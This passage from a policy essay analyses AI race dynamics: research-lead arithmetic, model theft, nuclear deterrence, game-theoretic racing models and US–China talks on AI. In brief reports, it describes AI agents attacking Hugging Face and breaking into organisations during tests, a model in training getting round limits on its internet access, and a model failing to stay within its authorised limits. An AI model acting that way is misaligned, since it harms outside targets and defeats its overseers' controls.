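The measured lags give a plausible range for L, the head start in the illustration based on Shulman and Armstrong's abstract. The table shows the research gap, L × g, for several values of the speed-up g.

| Lead (L) | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 10 | g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 6.7 years | 27 years |
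| 14 months | 14 months | 2.3 years | 12 years | 47 years |

If research runs twice as fast as before (g = 2), the leader gains a good market position and perhaps better drones, but hardly anything worth risking a nuclear war for. At g = 40, it could have a technological advantage as large as the coalition's in the Gulf War, which was 20 to 30 years. For an eight-month lead to grow that large, research must run 30 to 45 times as fast as before.

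Aschenbrenner forecast a lower g of a little over 10, or a century of military progress in somewhat less than a decade. He got gaps of decades by assuming a lead of one to three years. With the lead CAISI measured, the same speed-up produces a gap of about seven years. His argument therefore works only if the United States has a much longer lead than it now seems to have, or if acceleration is several times what he predicted.

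### Theft, copying and published weights

A rival that steals the leader's model does not have to spend eight months building its own. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, cites a RAND finding that the leading companies are years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and American prosecutors have accused a Chinese national of stealing AI secrets from Google. In May 2025 Anthropic claimed to be secure against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, which is a much lower standard than security against China. The German broadcaster DW reports that China has cut its lag from as much as five years to a few months, amid accusations of intellectual property theft. Nobody has shown how much of that progress is due to theft, and Chinese companies have also become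 very good at doing more with fewer chips.

Competitors can copy a model by training on its answers, as Anthropic says three Chinese companies did, but only while the leader sells access. A company that used its best model only for its own research would prevent this, but would give up the revenue that pays for its data centres.

Published weights mainly narrow the lead that the United States and China have over everyone else. They threaten the American lead over China less, since Chinese companies publish most of the best ones. AISI points out that developers cannot withdraw a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes,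 for roughly $1,000 each. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's AI agents attacked it in July.

A stolen model still needs chips to run on. Brundage expects compute to be the main limit on states that obtain a frontier model this way, and extending the illustration shows why this matters. Suppose the rival's research speeds up only h times because it can run fewer copies. After t months of its own intelligence explosion, it is behind by

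L × g + (g − h) × t

months of research at the old pace. If it steals the model after one month, with g = 10 and h = 5, it begins 10 months behind. A year later it is 70 months behind, nearly as far as a rival that started eight months late with equal compute. The choice of h is a guess, since five times the chips do not produce five times the research. But a lasting advantage in compute could do much of what a long head start would do, and thieves can't remove it. Export controls on chips could therefore matter more to a decisive advantage than security at the laboratories.

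### From research to weapons

Even in this illustration, the leader may have little time to turn its research into weapons and use them. A rival that starts eight months late and speeds up at the same rate is still only eight months behind on the calendar. If new weapons take three years to build and test, about as long as the Manhattan Project, the rival will have had 28 months of accelerated research by the time the leader's weapons are ready, and its own weapons will be due eight months later. The leader would have to win within those eight months, a much shorter period than the four-year American nuclear monopoly.

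Three years may be optimistic in peacetime, given that the Air Force's current robotic wingmen first flew 16 years after it proposed the idea. James Fearon, who also wrote for Perry World House and RAND, thinks the delay comes largely from people, since even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by organisations with different goals. He suspects that AGI would give the greatest military benefit to whichever country used it to reform its arms industry, which is partly a political problem. Robots that built factories could greatly shorten the delay, but Brundage, who expects very fast progress in software, makes no forecast for robotics.

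Software is the exception, because a state can use a new hacking tool immediately. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a second test, on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the target on about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on none.

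These tests show that AI can attack a small, badly defended company. The network had no human defenders, setting off alarms did not count against the model, and the testers gave it access to the network at the start. A nuclear command system is a much harder target, and the results provide little evidence about whether AI could break into one.

### Submarines, missile defences and command networks

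Fearon argues that AGI would be decisive only if it gave its owner either a reliable first strike against all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks both are unlikely, even for a superintelligence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. If the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about 99.9 per cent against each launcher. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a flaw in the sensors could spoil the whole attack. Fearon's main point is that the attacker couldn't rehearse against the real target, so it couldn't know whether even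 a very clever plan would work.

The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys or moving its launchers at random. No intelligence can predict random moves that it has no information about. Fearon cites the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any possible computer. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal, where ships that hunt submarines could not reach them.

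Missile defence has a similar weakness. An attacker can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. States can defend command networks against cyberattacks by cutting them off from outside systems and using printed codes. A cyberattack would disable a network only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

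On this view, even enormous economic growth would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by the United States. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a much stronger one.

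The weakest part of his case concerns people. He imagines an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control nuclear weapons, which he treats as something close to mind control, and admits that he does not know what a state could do about it. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe a more ordinary version of the threat in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, based on interviews with 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. A smartphone can exchange as many as 200 kinds of data with a phone mast, and data brokers sell some of them. With enough of this data, AI could identify the people who run a nuclear force, learn their routines, and send each of them tailored threats or false messages.

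None of this requires superintelligence, and air-gapping a network doesn't protect the people who operate it. Such an attack might delay or confuse retaliation, but the attacker would have to guess how many officers would fail to act, which is as hard to test as a strike on submarines. The interviews therefore show a vulnerability in nuclear forces, but they don't establish that anyone could rely on it to disarm a rival.

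On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked five Russian airbases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby, and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Shaw and colleagues cite the raid as evidence that cheap autonomous weapons threaten nuclear forces. Fearon mentions it because Ukraine smuggled the drones deep into Russia, as a nuclear state might smuggle bombs past a missile shield. Both inferences are reasonable. Bombers parked in the open are now very exposed, but the raid provides no evidence about submarines.

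A lead in AI could decide a regional war without deciding the wider rivalry, because nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its smaller interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize territory its rival cares about less, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If one side could find every intruder in its own networks while blinding the other's, it might win such a war quickly. If both could break into each other's systems, neither could trust its own equipment, and Fearon thinks this might make them slightly more cautious.

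### What the essays disagree about

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon considers the nuclear deterrent safe, while Brundage warns that a state might attack if it believed its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Both could be right, because a frightened government might attack even if its deterrent were safe. Karl Mueller of RAND writes that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Any account of how leaders will react is a forecast, which research on submarines cannot settle.

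Whether AI can find submarines is closer to a question of fact. Navies can measure how often their sensors detect their own boats, and mathematicians can check Geist's argument about computation. But the answers hold only for the sensors and decoys in use at the time, and most of the measurements are secret.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks AGI could make crises safer by forecasting how each side would react to a blockade or sanctions. She would therefore prefer a fast and open race to a long period of uncertainty. Fearon doubts that such forecasts could be reliable, because wars between nuclear powers depend on many small events and there are almost no past cases to learn from. Forecasters could partly test this by comparing AI predictions with the outcomes of smaller crises. Accurate predictions would support Kreps's view, but they would not show that AI could forecast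 a major crisis between nuclear powers.

The widest disagreement is about dates. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Kreps puts AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage also predicted that AI would probably surpass humans in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 solved 96 to 100 per cent of the competition problems in CAISI's mathematics tests. Competition problems are only a small part of mathematics, so his forecast had at best partly come true.

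Fearon says his argument does not depend much on these dates, but it does depend on the defender having time to respond. A government can scatter its launchers and build decoys fairly quickly, but new submarines take years. Nuclear states could probably adapt to AI that improved over a decade, as they have to earlier threats, but if it improved as suddenly as Brundage fears, they would have to rely mostly on the forces they already had.

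## Whether racing makes catastrophe more likely

Racing for a lead in AI could be dangerous even if the lead never became decisive. Developers who are afraid of coming second may skip tests and safeguards, and an accident with a powerful enough system could harm everyone. Most researchers who study this danger examine whether competition makes developers less careful, and assume that careless development is more likely to end in catastrophe. The answer depends partly on who is racing, because companies compete mainly for customers and governments could impose rules on all of them, while governments compete for power with no higher authority to restrain them.

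### How competition uses up safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

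Every team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The e stands for enmity, which is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win, so it has to work out when the follower would undercut it:

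1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ.
2. If the follower undercuts by just enough, it gets almost s − Δ, which is its chance of building the AI without a disaster.
3. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s.
4. Undercutting therefore pays only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

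The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, without tempting the follower. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but leave out these steps. It describes the safest stable outcome, since a follower that had committed itself to being more reckless than this would force the leader lower still. The risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e:

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
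|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability and safety on one scale and the model assumes that an AI built without any precautions will certainly cause a disaster. Someone who expects AI to be easy to control can reject the percentages and still accept that the model is right about what raises or lowers the risk.

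### A bigger lead or less hostility

At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 while keeping the lead at 0.2 removes the risk. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a bigger lead, so they support chip controls and tighter security at the laboratories, whereas Katzke and Futerman want rivals to trust each other enough to hold back.

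The risk in the model depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so the model supports neither camp. A policy that doubles both leaves the risk unchanged. For example, the risk is 60 per cent with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, and also with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1. American chip controls may have increased both, by holding Chinese companies back and deepening Beijing's distrust, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

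Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leader to use its lead for safety. In the model the leader always does, because it values a narrow win as much as a wide one. But a government that wanted to stay far ahead would keep part of its lead, and the risk would be higher than the formula gives. Trump's stated aim of unchallenged dominance makes this a real possibility.

"Enmity" here is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from a disaster, and it need not involve any dislike. A company that would go bankrupt in either case has an enmity close to 1 even if its managers like their competitors, since its shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. A government that fears extinction far more than defeat has a low enmity even towards a hostile state. In the race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues, total defeat with C = 3 corresponds to an enmity of 0.25. Companies may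 therefore be under more pressure than states to cut corners, despite being less hostile to each other.

### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions, so the race is safer. With n teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is µ/(n + 1). That gap is a third of the range with two teams but only a sixth with five, so the leader in a larger race can take fewer precautions before falling behind.

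Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row of the table. But they can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

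Complete ignorance is the safest condition. Teams become reckless when they discover that they are weak or that a rival is close behind, and a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, cannot discover either. At the lower level of enmity, however, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that this last result holds quite widely for races between states. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart in the race compete less, while states that are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, unless a small lead in performance almost settles who wins. Frontier AI developers' capabilities are partly public, because outsiders test released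 models every few weeks but not unreleased ones.

### When a lead is dangerous

In the 2013 model a bigger lead never does harm, because a follower that stays behind cannot win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper they describe as preliminary, because in their model a follower may win by deploying early. Two states learn about a risky technology over time, and either can deploy the version it has now or wait until it understands the technology better and can use it more safely.

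A simplified calculation shows when it would. Suppose a state expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Losing costs it e, and a disaster costs it 1. Waiting therefore costs e, and deploying costs d + e(1 − p − d) on average. Deploying is better when

e × p > d × (1 − e)

Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5 and a 30 per cent chance of winning, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.05, so the state gambles. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent, the left side falls to 0.025 while the right side stays at 0.05, so the state does not gamble. It also does not gamble if its chance of winning is 30 per cent but enmity is only 0.2, because the left side is then 0.06 and the right side is 0.08.

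The most dangerous rival is a hostile one that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance with a system it understood better, so a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a close race is more dangerous when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker one is not very capable, because the weaker state then holds back until it catches up.

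The weaker state in the race-or-pause model is tempted to gamble in the same way. A wider American lead could therefore make the race more dangerous, unless it were wide enough to make China give up. Nobody knows whether the present lead of about seven months is in the dangerous range. Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in this model. While the effect of a given lead is so uncertain, reducing enmity is the safer choice, provided a government knows how to do it.

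Better safety technology can also make disaster more likely. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster each time. Above about 20 per cent, both wait at first, and if they draw level they use only a less powerful version. Reducing the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the overall chance of disaster. Further reductions do help, because the states are already deploying their most powerful version.

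Governments have accepted serious accident risks before to gain a military advantage. Stafford and colleagues cite a figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents in the United States during the Second World War, while the US military was moving rapidly from biplanes to jets. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him, although he knew that a foolish act by a subordinate could start a nuclear war. These cases do not show how much less risk the US government would have accepted without a rival.

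Experiments can compare such conditions, but only with small stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 330 people play a racing game in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward. An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps forward and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

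The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe moves. In a later, exploratory analysis, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90 per cent, which is modest evidence that one player's recklessness encourages the other's. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest statistical models and not significant in the other. The experiment also provides little evidence about shared catastrophes, because setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

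### Companies racing for a prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, if the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed. Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

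*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a similar race with illustrative numbers. The model covers the period in which AI advances from automating the programming side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company.

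| Case | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule that suits the companies best | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent is an input that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He adjusts the strength of competition so that three racing companies need 18 months. The comparisons between rows are more informative, though they also depend on his assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, even a common rule would not slow the companies, because delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems.

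A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The companies would also raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. This is the same reaction as in the model by Stafford and colleagues, but here it cancels only some of the benefit.

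*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two companies could slow down without any rule requiring it. In its model, each company can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the more capable company is ahead of what safety research can handle. If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, racing at full speed regardless of the rival is no longer stable. At levels in between, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

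One of their examples falls in this middle range. Two evenly matched companies each get 0.400 times their starting profit if both keep pace with safety research, and 0.345 if both race, so restraint is better for both. But a company that is slightly ahead and slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, a little less than the 0.345 it would get by continuing to race, so it has no reason to slow down unless it expects the rival to follow.

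Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder to sustain, because a company that hides its best model can build up a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Ignorance was safest in the 2013 result because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so a team could learn that a rival was close but not that it had broken its word. When companies can respond to each other, they need to see what the others are doing. Publishing more about capabilities may therefore be harmful in an unrestrained race but necessary to end one.

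### How the companies behaved in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is the clearest evidence of competitive pressure from the year, because Anthropic explicitly made its caution depend on the size of its lead, as the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*.

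Events in the summer seemed to suggest the opposite. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

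In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got round the restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. The company promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

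Competition evidently does not prevent a company from stopping on its own for a few weeks. But these companies stopped after their own systems had attacked outsiders, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A company has much less reason to stop for the danger described in the models, which has not yet materialised and would fall mostly on other people. The summer pauses also overlapped, so each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up revenue from a finished product without knowing for how long.

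Leading figures in the industry also said publicly that they were going too fast. Within a week of GPT-6 Astra's release in early September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, a senior scientist at OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei published his call to slow down a few days later, and Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI.

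People who feel trapped in a race would likely call for government intervention. But critics warned that intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Companies' statements don't show which motive is stronger, because a company would ask for the same rule whether it feared the race or wanted to protect its profits.

The concessions a company makes without waiting for others are more revealing. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators might reveal capabilities that a company would otherwise hide, which is useful if Fudenberg and Koh are right about secrecy. But neither man committed his company to slowing down, and both were still waiting for someone to impose a limit on everyone at once.

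### Why the government did not bind them

The US government could do that for American companies, but it declined. In late September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. A few days later six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, each company has as much to gain from speeding up as it did before the accord, although the audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work.

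Trump's main argument against regulation was the rivalry with China, so competition between states is blocking the remedy for competition between companies. The 12-month delay in Gan's model, which leaves out foreign rivals, is longer than the average American lead, but the argument is much weaker against rules that would delay development by a few weeks. Trump also dislikes regulation for other reasons, so his refusal does not show how much of the pressure comes from China.

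Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are some evidence that states feel less pressure to race each other than companies do. A government that thought second place was nearly as bad as a catastrophe would probably not have held back its own frontier models to protect its chipmakers.

This could change quickly if either government came to believe that superintelligence was near and would be decisive. Enmity in the model's sense would then rise, even if relations between the two countries stayed the same, because coming second would be worse. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, such a race would also encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the two countries to work together on safety research. The companies' leaders can ask a government to slow them all down, but Washington and Beijing could slow each other down only through an agreement that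 each could verify.

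## Whether rivals can agree on limits and check them

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had promised to keep humans in control of some weapons and to talk to each other about AI accidents. They had not agreed to limit how capable AI becomes or to allow inspections. Inspectors could probably check a limit on the largest training runs, but each state would have to open its data centres to its rival. Keeping humans in control of weapons requires much less of a government than such a limit, but is much harder to check.

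### From Lima to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise is clear, and neither president gave up anything he was known to want, but it covers only that decision and provides no way to check compliance.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, on AI in general, "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

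Their accounts differed even on vocabulary. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Their accounts differed again two months later, on a more important matter.

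Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, AsiaOne reports, Bessent described their agreement on military AI in at least two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose to attack a single truck would break the first version but probably not the second. Read literally, the first version would also rule out the Phalanx guns that have defended American warships for decades. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

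VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither of the official Chinese accounts from Xinhua mentions military decisions. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

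| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2024 | Written | Written |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Written | Also announced |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken, by Bessent | Absent from Xinhua's accounts |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Spoken, by Trump | A general call to coordinate on AI safety |

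Xi may have accepted the military pledge but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have made a general remark about human control sound more specific than it was. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the 2024 statement remains the firmer commitment, although it covers much less.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November, without saying what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same event he said "Whoever wins SI wins", quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A Chinese economist told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That is a fair description of American policy, since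 three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres.

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen to issue a joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In it, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

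The dialogue announced in September was due to meet by November. Xinhua's accounts and the report of Bessent's interview describe only what the leaders discussed, so they do not show whether officials met separately. More recent news concerns older military channels. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

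Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text that defined "major military actions" would be real progress after Shenzhen. But tariffs and chips will compete for their attention. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the latest American controls.

### Agreeing on what counts as an incident

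In the September announcement, the White House did not define "incident". The United States and the Soviet Union were more exact in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war.

VOA asked several specialists what an AI channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a low threshold, under which a government would report any AI agent that broke into websites or other internet resources in the other country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The low threshold might produce so many calls that officials stopped paying attention, but with the higher one, the first call might not come until after the harm had occurred.

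Liu Chong, who works at a Chinese state-linked institute, has proposed that the United States and China agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response, so that they would not need a single threshold. For example, technical staff might exchange notes within a few days about an agent that had strayed onto a foreign website, while the presidents might speak within an hour about an intrusion into a nuclear command network. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also thinks that incidents affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Shared terms would also help prevent misunderstandings. Without them, an American official who reported a "loss of control" might mean that an agent had ignored an instruction, while a Chinese official might think that nobody could switch it off.

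Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it cannot share information it does not have. It would also need technical staff to judge the reports. In July, OpenAI took several days to find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the American government was behind the attack.

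An incident channel needs less verification than an arms limit because a government that receives a warning can look for the intruder in its own networks. It cannot easily check the sender's claim that the attack was an accident, and a state that attacked on purpose could use the channel to make that claim. The channel can therefore reduce confusion, but governments would still need intelligence on each other's intentions.

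Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that relations now allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out a global inspection agency, but not necessarily a treaty under which two states inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

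### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Their group of experts had instructions to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The group was to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

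The General Assembly decides by majority. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York, with Russia voting against. The United States supported that resolution but voted against the next one in 2025. A majority can start treaty talks but can't make the states with the most advanced weapons join.

Governments also disagree about what they would be limiting. In papers submitted in Geneva, China called an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, worked without any human involvement, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately and could learn beyond what its makers expected. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China could support a ban on such weapons and still build almost any other autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which may mean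 only that a commander decides when to switch a weapon on. Bessent's broader version of the Shenzhen pledge is stricter than either policy, which is another reason to doubt that the two presidents meant it literally.

### What inspectors could count

An agreement on frontier AI could limit training runs, chips, data centres or the uses of finished models. Each limit is open to a different kind of cheating and requires states to reveal different secrets.

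| What the agreement limits | How inspectors could check | What a state could hide | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Chip records, saved copies of the model | Runs on undeclared chips, or runs disguised as other work | Model designs and training methods |
| Chips | Factory output, serial numbers, spot counts | Smuggled chips and secret production | Total computing power and sources of supply |
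| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small sites, or sites inside factories and military bases | Where to strike in a war |
| Uses | Records of what models do, tests | Copies of a model running elsewhere | Customers' data and military plans |

Chips are the easiest of these to count. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a maker can give each chip a number that is hard to remove. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia similarly gave each long-range missile its own identifier, exchanged lists, and let inspectors compare the missiles at a base with the list.

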